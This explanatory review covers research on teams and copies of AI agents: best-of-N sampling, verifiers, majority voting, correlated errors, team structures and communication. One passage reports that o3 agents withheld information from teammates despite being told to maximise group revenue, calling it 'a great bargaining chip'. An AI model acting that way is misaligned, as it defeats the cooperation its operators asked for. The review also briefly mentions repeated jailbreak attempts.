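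The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Working alone, two of the models most often used to run such agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly. On MoltBook, at least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. These rates were low mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments.

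The discussions reached the right answer to three of the 35 questions that got comments, compared with five for GPT-5.2 alone and seven for Sonnet 4.6. Li and colleagues also removed any explicit answers from the discussions and showed the rest to nine models. Three models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. These differences are too small to mean much. For example, GPT-5.2 rose from three correct answers to five after reading the discussions, but it had also got five in the earlier comparison without reading them.

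The results were clearer on easier tasks. Li and colleagues posted 103 grade-school math problems with the necessary facts scattered across several comments. Ninety-three of the problems got no response, but 11 of the 12 comments that attempted a solution were correct. They also made 50 posts asking agents to continue a count, for example by adding two to the last number. Thirty-five got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the other 15 gave the right next number.

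The agents could often do the work but had no particular reason to. The test is good evidence that putting millions of agents on one website doesn't make them work together, but poor evidence about a team whose operator gives every member the same task.

The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark instead measures how good a teammate a single model is. Wu, Pappu and colleagues published it in November 2026 in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, with results for 18 models. Its 240 tasks cover eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information, handling conflict, taking the initiative and refusing unsafe shortcuts. Each model does a task alone with all the facts, then in a small team where everyone behaves well, and finally in a team where a scripted teammate causes trouble. The other teammates are different AI models, not copies of the one under test.

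Only tasks that a model solved alone count toward its score. Gemini 4 Argon, at a high reasoning setting, had the best score, 82.2 out of 100. At their default settings, the models scored 20 to 47 points lower with the difficult teammate than in the well-behaved team. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always refused unsafe shortcuts. But when a teammate pushed for a worse deal and threatened to leave, they reached the best deal for the team in only 14% of runs.

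The results resemble c in that models that were better at one aspect of teamwork tended to be better at the others, except in conflicts, where the better teammates gave in more. But general capability explains much of a model's score, so this pattern may largely reflect how able the models are, as Bates and Gupta argued for people. Even so, models of nearly equal general capability differed by up to 11 points. Wu and colleagues haven't yet tested whether a model's score predicts how much it contributes to other teams. Woolley's team ran a similar kind of test using the game of checkers.

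The scoring rule also prevents the benchmark from detecting an assembly bonus. It counts only tasks that the model can already solve alone, so a team can at best match the single model's score.

Its results do suggest that weaker models lose more of their ability when they join a team. In the well-behaved teams, the flagship models succeeded on 96–98% of the tasks they had solved alone, compared with 84% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 86% for GPT-6 Luna. Some of that gap may be luck, because each model tried each task alone only once, and a weaker model is more likely to have passed by chance. With the difficult teammate, Haiku 5.5 scored 52 and Luna 43, against 71 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 77 for GPT-6 Astra. The gap was widest when something needed doing and nobody had asked for it. Astra acted in 87% of those tests, Luna in 8% and Haiku 5.5 in 5%. Haiku 5.5 earned by far the most points per dollar,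 but extra copies won't help if they all overlook the same unassigned job.

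## How far can copies get without communicating?

When copies work independently, someone still needs a way to choose among their answers. A proof checker, an incomplete test suite and a majority vote can produce very different results from the same answers, so the method of choosing matters as much as the number of copies.

### With a perfect verifier

A perfect verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, as in the earlier formula. Coverage is the average of this probability over all the problems, each with its own p.

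Suppose each attempt by a weak model has a 10% chance of solving any given problem in one half of a test and no chance of solving any in the other half. Its coverage after n attempts is half of 1 − 0.9^n, which is 5% for one attempt, 33% for ten and 41% for 16. So 16 attempts are enough to pass a strong model that solves 40% of the problems in a single attempt. But the weak model's coverage can never exceed 50%, so no number of attempts would pass a strong model that solves 60%. Someone who applied the weak model's average success rate of 5% to every problem would calculate coverage as 1 − 0.95^n and wrongly expect it to reach 60% after 18 attempts.

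The 16 attempts are cheaper than one strong run only if the strong run costs more than 16 times as much as a weak one.

### The early experiments

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, for up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap model with public weights, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, it solved 56% at least once, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

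That was not a win at equal cost. At the prices Brown and colleagues give, 250 attempts came to $1.80 per issue, about ten times the cost of one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a much smaller number was enough to beat single attempts by the strong models when all of them used the same agent software:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
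| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Results on other tasks were mixed. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, but none of the Pythia models, another family of small models, solved any problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues also compared two Llama 3 models given the same amount of computation. The 8-billion-parameter model covered more problems than the 70-billion-parameter model on three math benchmarks, but the larger model nearly always covered more on contest problems.

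In *The Larger the Better?*, Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison within the Code Llama family. On two sets of short programming tasks, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models beat the 70-billion one by up to 15% when given equal computation. On harder tasks, the smallest model fell slightly behind as computation increased, but the 13-billion model stayed competitive or ahead.

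*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on high-school competition math. It sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the small model got them right in 2,048 attempts. On questions the small model sometimes solved, extra computation often let it match or beat the larger one. On the hardest level, no way of using the extra computation made much difference.

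This experiment is a less direct test of independent copies for two reasons. Snell and colleagues had no perfect verifier, so they used a trained model to score the answers, and in some tests they trained the small model to revise its earlier attempts. Their "equal computation" also included the computation used to train the larger model. If people use a model lightly, so that it generates 0.08 tokens for every token of its training text, the small model can use about 258 times its usual computation on each question. If people use it heavily, at 11 tokens per training token, the small model can use only about 16 times. The small model did best under light use, but a popular commercial model is more likely to be used heavily.

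All these models are obsolete, but similar results still appear. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that uses past security fixes to look for flaws in software. Ten runs of the small model GPT-5 mini on the image library Pillow covered 97–99% of what each of several stronger models reported. Each GPT-5 mini run cost $161 on average, and one run of Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $330. However, the repeated runs stopped before the step that checks whether a reported flaw is real, and a model that raises more false alarms will also cover more of what another model reports.

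### Why coverage rises so slowly

On any single problem, each extra attempt cuts the chance that every attempt has failed by the same factor, but the unsolved share of a whole benchmark falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how both can be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

In a simple case where the problems' success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging (1 − p)^k over the problems gives an unsolved share of 1/(k + 1) after k attempts. That is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 99. A problem with a 50% success rate has only a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after ten attempts. The problems still unsolved are mostly those with very low success rates, and these problems determine how fast the unsolved share falls.

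More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) near p = 0, the unsolved share after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b), a power law. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law implies a tail of very hard problems. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts when b = 1, the evenly spread case, and 16 times as many when b = 0.25.

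Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in math results and in repeated attempts to jailbreak models (trick them into answering harmful requests). Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers succeeded with every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, so the model had no tail of very hard prompts, and its curve improved faster than any power law.

Researchers can use this result to forecast the curve by estimating the spread of single-attempt success rates from a modest number of runs. In simulated data, this method reached the same accuracy as extending the curve directly, with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. The forecast still depends on an assumption about the problems the model has not solved in any run, some of which may have a success rate of exactly zero.

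### When wrong answers get through

Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. If a model is right with probability p, then a share p of its attempts are right and pass, and a share f(1 − p) are wrong and pass, so an accepted answer is right with probability p / (p + f(1 − p)). If 5% of wrong answers pass, this probability is 69% for a model with p = 0.1 and 97% for a model with p = 0.6.

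This formula does not include the number of attempts. Extra attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they do not make the accepted answer to a given problem more reliable. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude that a weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes, if its accepted answers are right less often than a strong model's single attempts.

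An imperfect verifier changes the result of the earlier example. Suppose the weak model again solves half of the problems on 10% of attempts and never solves the rest, but 5% of its wrong answers pass the verifier, and the user takes the first answer that passes. After 16 attempts, the user has right answers to 32% of the problems, compared with 41% under a perfect verifier. More attempts can raise this only to about 34%, so the weak model no longer overtakes even the strong model that solves 40%.

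The accepted answers also become less reliable over the whole set of problems as the number of attempts grows. With one attempt per problem, 51% of them are right. This falls to 43% with 16 attempts and eventually to 34%. The first answers to pass come mostly from problems the model can solve, and later ones increasingly come from problems it can't.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of simple Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has an original set of tests and a later, much more thorough one. They used the original tests to accept solutions and the thorough ones to grade them. The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted solutions were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Brown and colleagues could not have seen this effect, because they used the same tests to select successful attempts and to grade them.

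In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues penalized each wrong solution that passed. When the penalty was four times the reward for a right solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even though the attempts themselves were free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. When the penalty was low, the best number was much higher for some models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

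Most of the false acceptances came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so an operator may gain more from improving the tests than from running more attempts. If only 0.5% of wrong answers pass, an accepted answer from the model with p = 0.1 is right 96% of the time, which is almost as often as an accepted answer from the stronger model under the weaker tests. A proof checker prevents false acceptances almost entirely, provided that the formal statement it checks is the one its author meant to prove.

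An operator without tests can ask a model to judge the attempts. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on command-line tasks. The model solved 42.0% of one set of tasks with a single attempt and 85.0% at least once in 32 attempts. When it picked the most promising of the 32, its choice was right for 54.2% of tasks, which recovered 28% of the possible gain. On a harder set, the corresponding figures were 21.6%, 56.2% and 35.8%. In 2024, Hassid and colleagues found that when code had to be chosen without tests, the best-ranked of many outputs from a small model was worse than one output from a large model at equal computation.

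### Voting without a verifier

The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with the same probability p. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 if p is above one half and falls toward 0 if p is below it. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. With p = 0.4, the figures are 25% and 2%.

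When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as no single wrong answer gets more. Copies of one model all draw their answers from the same distribution, so a large vote settles on whatever answer that model gives most often. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that voting and coverage can therefore move in opposite directions. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, adding copies makes it nearly certain both that at least one copy gives the right answer and that the vote picks the wrong one.

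Their data show how large this gap can be. They analyzed 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, at each of 500 math problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45%, with nearly all of the gain coming in the first 64 attempts, while coverage reached 88%. Only 20% of the problems had a right answer in more than half of the attempts, but voting also picked the right answer on many others because the wrong answers were scattered.

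Brown and colleagues found the same plateau in 2024, at around 100 attempts. When they went from 100 attempts to 10,000 with Llama 3 8B on math problems, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When voting or a scoring model chose the final answer, the share of problems solved rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### How many voters is a correlated group worth?

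Condorcet's theorem also assumes independence, and voters who tend to be wrong together add less. Let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' being right. With N independent voters, the share who are right has variance p(1 − p)/N. Correlation adds a covariance for every pair of voters, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The group's vote share is then only as steady as that of a smaller independent group, whose size is the effective number of voters:

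N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, a hundred voters count as about five independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is five here.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) roughly converts this number into accuracy by assuming the vote share follows a bell curve. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of 100 independent voters is right about 98% of the time, but with ρ = 0.2 it is right only about 67% of the time.

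That estimate can be far off, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that when voters are independent once one accounts for everything they share, a very large group is wrong in exactly those situations where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose copies answer yes-or-no questions and are right 82% of the time on half of them and 38% on the other half. They average 60%, with ρ about 0.2, and a vote among very many copies gets 50% right, which is worse than one copy. If they are instead right 71% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 16% on the rest, the average and ρ are the same, but the vote gets 80% because the typical copy is wrong on only a fifth of the questions.

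### How similar are the mistakes?

Nearly all the correlation between copies of one model comes from some problems being harder for that model than others. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions with the same small Llama model and found that its success rate on a given problem hardly changed between them. The correlation between attempts on a given problem was about 0.0007, so those attempts were practically independent. Over the whole set of problems, the correlation was 0.40. In Brown and colleagues' data for two Llama 3 models on two math benchmarks, the correlation over all problems ranged from 0.41 to 0.61.

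Correlations that high make any number of attempts worth about two in the formula. This means repeating the same problems adds little information about a model's average score, so a tester should add new problems instead. Bay and Yearick warn against reading the formula's result as a limit on what the copies can do. Coverage can keep rising with more attempts, and voting is limited separately by how often the model's most common answer is right.

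In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two different models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. They compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

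Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key would cause good models to be marked wrong for the same answer. Even if it does, a vote among these models would be no more useful.

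In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much similar errors weaken a panel of models. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

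Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. So some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, and a panel might do better on questions with clear answers. But more elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved, even with access to the right answers.

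### Does mixing models help?

Mixing models can still help when they fail on different questions. Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026) tested a method called ModelSwitch in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* It divides a fixed number of attempts equally among several models. The first model uses its share, and if all its answers agree, the process stops. Otherwise the next model does the same. If no model gives the same answer every time, the answers are put to a vote, which gives more weight to models whose own answers are more consistent and to models with a better record.

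The method relies on a pattern Chen and colleagues found in all six models they examined on two math benchmarks. The more a model's 16 answers to a question agreed, the more likely they were to be right. Confidently wrong answers occurred, but much less often than confidently right ones.

With up to 16 attempts per question, a mixture of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 79.7% on the math benchmark MathBench. With voting among 16 of its own attempts, Gemini alone scored 75.3% and GPT-4o mini alone scored 72.7%. Stopping early reduced the number of attempts by an average of 34% across six benchmarks.

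Chen and colleagues also tried two small open models, with 9 and 8 billion parameters. With seven attempts between them, they scored 69% on MathBench, about the same as a single attempt by Llama 3.1 70B (68.7%). Seven such attempts take roughly as much computation as one by the larger model, if the answers are equally long. With 48 attempts the pair scored 75%, more than the 73.7% that the 9-billion-parameter model scored alone by voting among 512 attempts.

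These results look better than Kohli's partly because the comparison is easier. ModelSwitch was compared with a vote among copies of one model, or with a single attempt by a larger one, while Kohli's panel was compared with its best member. ModelSwitch also has more information, because it samples the same model repeatedly and can tell from the answers when that model is unsure. Kohli's judges cast only one vote each, which gives no measure of their confidence.

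Chen and colleagues recommend using a few models of comparable ability, and choosing different models rather than versions of the same one. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such combinations will be harder to find among more capable models, because more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

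## Does communication between copies help?

Copies that work alone can't use one another's discoveries. If one copy finds out why the calendar shows the wrong hour but runs out of budget before fixing it, every other copy has to find the cause again. Communication can prevent this repeated work, but it takes time and tokens, and it can spread a wrong idea through the whole group. In experiments up to November 2026, communication helped most when agents could check a teammate's result before building on it. It usually used more time and tokens without improving the result when the work had to happen in a fixed order or nobody could tell a good contribution from a bad one.

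### Four ways to connect agents

Isolated agents don't communicate, and a program combines their results at the end. In an all-to-all team, every agent can message every other. In an orchestrated team, workers communicate only with the orchestrator. A mixed team also has an orchestrator, but its workers can message one another too. Other arrangements fall in between, such as the parallel small teams that Wang and colleagues study, which share nothing with one another.

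An all-to-all team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might need to communicate, which is 45 pairs for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred. An orchestrator needs only one link per worker, but it has to read everything the workers send, and each round lasts as long as the slowest worker takes.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this overhead in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who counted matching wrong answers.) The agent teams they tested usually had three workers. A turn is one step of reasoning and response.

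| Arrangement | Turns per task | Extra turns | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 46.6% |
| Isolated | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| All-to-all | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Orchestrated | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Mixed | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

On average, the teams that communicated took about four to six times as many turns as a single agent and solved about the same number of tasks. But the results varied greatly between kinds of work.

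### Financial analysis and planning

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in all five arrangements. One model was retired before they ran the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. They kept the prompts and tools the same. Teams and single agents also had the same limit on total work, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

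The changes in this table are relative to the single agent. In financial analysis, for example, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, an increase of 80.8%.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrated) | +57% (isolated) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (all-to-all) | −35% (isolated) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (all-to-all) | −11% (isolated) |
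| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (isolated) | −19.2% (orchestrated) |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −2.1% (mixed) | −14.9% (isolated) |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −39.1% (mixed) | −70.0% (isolated) |

The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One agent could read news about regulation, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent looked into these topics one after another and made little progress on any of them.

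The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, where a player combines materials to make objects. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in the right places and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third craft the wall. But looking up a recipe is instant, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

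Planning is also hard to divide among agents because each move changes what is possible next. An agent planning the fifth move needs the result of the fourth. A single agent has the whole history, while a team member relies on a teammate's summary, which may leave out an important detail. With a fixed token budget, writing summaries also leaves fewer tokens for the plan itself.

Teams do sometimes plan better than a single agent. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents had to plan routes that didn't collide, and software showed each agent how its changes affected the others. On the larger tasks, a team of six found better plans than a single agent in half the median search time. Combining the agents' proposals helped when software checked the combination first, but not when it merged them all unchecked.

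### How far to trust the 45% rule

Kim and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that adding agents lowers performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, because a capable agent leaves few failures for a team to fix while the coordination overhead stays the same. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software issues and command-line tasks. Office work is a partial exception, since teams in which every agent communicated with every other did slightly better than a single agent that already solved 63% of the tasks.

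The 45% threshold is at best a rough guide, because its exact value has weak statistical support. Kim and colleagues calculated it by dividing one fitted coefficient by another, and the numerator was indistinguishable from zero. The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the coefficient that expresses the negative returns was no longer significant (p = 0.105). A related coefficient remained significant, but it shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better.

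They also report that teams of isolated agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for all-to-all teams and 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator that checked the workers' output. These numbers are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how much more often the teams failed. Isolated teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so isolated teams failed about 1.2 times as often.

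The isolated teams also had an unusual handicap, because the program that combined their answers joined them together without comparing them, testing them or taking a vote. Their poor results show that somebody has to check answers before combining them, but are not evidence against best-of-N with a good verifier.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict success rates. It explained 37% of the variance in configurations not used to fit it. A simpler version, based only on the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The full version identified the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases from the same benchmarks. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to web research by three newer AI models, it wrongly predicted each time that a mixed team would do best.

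All the models in the main experiment now have successors, and the two software benchmarks had only 20 tasks each. Single agents also got five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as mixed teams, which is hard to reconcile with equal token use and nearly equal success rates. If the teams used more tokens, they would look worse in a comparison at equal token use. The contrast between financial analysis and planning is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but the precise formulas probably aren't reliable.

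### Amdahl's law

Even when a task splits well, some of it usually has to happen in order. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and one of those hours is work that can't be divided. Nine agents can share the other nine hours of work and finish the job in two hours total, five times as fast. A million agents would still need that one hour, so the speed-up can never be more than tenfold.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, expresses this as a formula. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel, s workers can speed up the job by at most

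1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the work must be done in sequence, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of two, however many workers there are. The law assumes that dividing the work and communicating take no time, so real teams should do worse.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one to five copies of the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team worked on a coding project with 20 subtasks, such as a library of math functions. Eighteen subtasks were independent of one another in the most parallel version of a project, and ten were in the middle version. In the most sequential version, 16 depended on one another. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from five agents to about 3.6 times, 1.7 times and 1.2 times for these three versions, respectively.

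In the first experiment, each agent received its subtasks in advance. The speed-ups ranked in the order the law predicts, and the most sequential projects gained almost nothing from extra agents. Even on the most parallel projects, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the maximum speed-up.

In the second experiment, the agents had to divide the work themselves. The median speed-up across all projects fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical self-organizing team took longer than a single agent. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's finished work and started on functions before their dependencies existed. They also spent more rounds exchanging messages without completing anything.

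One advantage of self-organizing teams was that a teammate could take over a slow agent's work, so the others spent less time waiting. The median wait was 1.4 seconds a round, compared with 2.6 seconds when assignments were fixed.

On the most sequential projects, teams with fixed assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but worked only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organizing teams, token use rose with the number of agents but speed did not. Mieczkowski and colleagues knew in advance which subtasks depended on which, so real projects may be harder still.

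A team is more likely to make up for its fixed overhead on larger jobs. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) compares one agent with a parallel team on programs with bugs in many modules. The single agent was efficient on small programs, but its repair time grew roughly in proportion to the number of modules. A round of parallel repairs took only as long as its slowest agent, so the team was faster once programs had enough modules.

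### When teams talk themselves out of a good answer

Communication can make an answer worse. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) used a psychology task in which a group stranded on the Moon must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. They gave one agent in a team of four the expert reasoning behind NASA's ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert agent's own. When they told the team who the expert was, the team still had 82% more error, so failing to recognize the expert wasn't the main problem.

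The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised too readily. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because spacesuits already control their temperature. A teammate praised the argument and then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three psychology tasks, teams whose members compromised more did significantly worse. Teams of eight also fell further behind their expert than teams of two did. But the same habit meant that an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

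These discussions used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both old and small. Pappu and colleagues also formed teams of different and mostly stronger models for ordinary benchmarks, with 100 questions each. They report that the teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%, but that is by Tindale and Larson's "truth wins" standard, which counts every question that at least one member got right alone. The comparison with the best single model looks quite different:

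| Benchmark | Team | Team with a hint | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the team came within two points of its best member, a difference too small to matter with 100 questions. It did clearly worse only on MATH-500. With the hint, which identified the member with the most expertise on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four benchmarks. Nobody could give this hint in practice, because Pappu and colleagues chose the expert by checking which models had answered correctly. The results therefore show that discussion wastes much of what a team's members know, but they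 don't show that it usually leaves the team far below its best member.

No copy is a permanent expert, but one that has just found the cause of a bug temporarily knows more about that bug than its teammates do. They might still compromise between its correct diagnosis and their own guesses.

### When agents don't share

In Pappu and colleagues' tests, the experts at least told the others what they knew. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied whether agents share information when they lose nothing by doing so. Ten copies of the same model held 100 pieces of information between them, and each task required four pieces. Each agent was instructed to maximize the group's revenue, and could ask for a piece, send a copy of one it held, or submit a finished task. A simple program that always asked for missing pieces, always sent requested ones and submitted finished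 tasks immediately completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

Ten copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 34 tasks, 17% of that number, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models, there was no significant relationship between capability and results, although the paper's title suggests one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, had the best result at 79%.

To find out what was going wrong, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. This suggests that o3 could do the work but held information back. In its private reasoning, 39% of its notes also mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. One note called some information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining.

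Automating the requests may also have changed how the models behaved. o3-mini answered 95% of requests and reached 50% of the maximum without automation, but reached 17% with it. Having teammates ask for everything they needed should not have made a model do worse if it was simply unwilling to share.

Small changes to the rules helped a lot. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, and spelling out the best policy doubled GPT-5 mini's. Newer models may depend less on such changes, since the flagship models in Wu and colleagues' well-behaved teams lost very little.

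### When agents share too much

If agents share everything, their ideas can become too similar, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulations. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 10,000 research proposals that groups of agents wrote after a discussion. In each setting, groups held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3. The paper measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains.

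As groups grew from three agents to seven, diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by the number of agents shows that total diversity rose slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.3, so the extra agents added little variety but did not reduce it. There was no reason to expect diversity to grow in proportion to the group, because each discussion produced a single proposal regardless of how many agents took part.

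The comparison between types of group is stronger evidence, because the number of proposals was the same. Leaderless groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.08 for diversity, compared with 4.65 for groups playing experts from different fields. Groups with a designated leader scored nearly as low as the experts. The experts' proposals got slightly higher marks for quality, 8.50 out of ten against 7.88, but another AI model gave those marks.

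Chen and colleagues also found that agents' ideas stayed more varied when the agents wrote them down before seeing anyone else's, or when they split into subgroups. These methods suit an open search for ideas. When a question has one right answer, it is often better for the agents to agree, provided they agree on that answer.

### Building on verified progress

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that communication helps. Identical agents worked on the same task with a shared folder, but no orchestrator or fixed roles. Each agent had to choose an approach that no teammate had claimed and post its results with evidence. It could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it had to keep some variation of its own. These rules were meant to keep the agents from all copying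 the same early idea.

The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it can tell when it has completed a level. On each game, Park and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone 64 times, and teams of three and five copies 20 times each.

| Agents | Games solved when independent | Games solved as a team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
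|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

Single agents failed one of the games in all 64 attempts, but teams of five solved it in 65% of theirs. Even if a single agent's true success rate were 4.6%, about the highest plausible after 64 failures, at least one of five agents working independently would solve the game only 21% of the time. Most of the difference must therefore come from communication, which lets one agent get past an obstacle and another continue from there.

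The gains came from only four of the 25 games, and no team of five solved any of the others. The teams also used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But matching a team of three took 13 independent agents, which used 3.8 times as many tokens as the team, and matching a team of five took 33, which used 4.9 times as many. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, independent agents did better, because the teams had spent tokens on coordination and had not yet discovered much to share.

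The method also worked on research problems that took days. In one, agents wrote a program to pack irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. Four communicating copies of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the model's best solo run and 0.894 for the best earlier result. In another, agents compressed a program that recognizes handwritten digits while keeping its accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol got it down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours. The best human solution was 2,461 bytes, and the best single agent's was 3,160.

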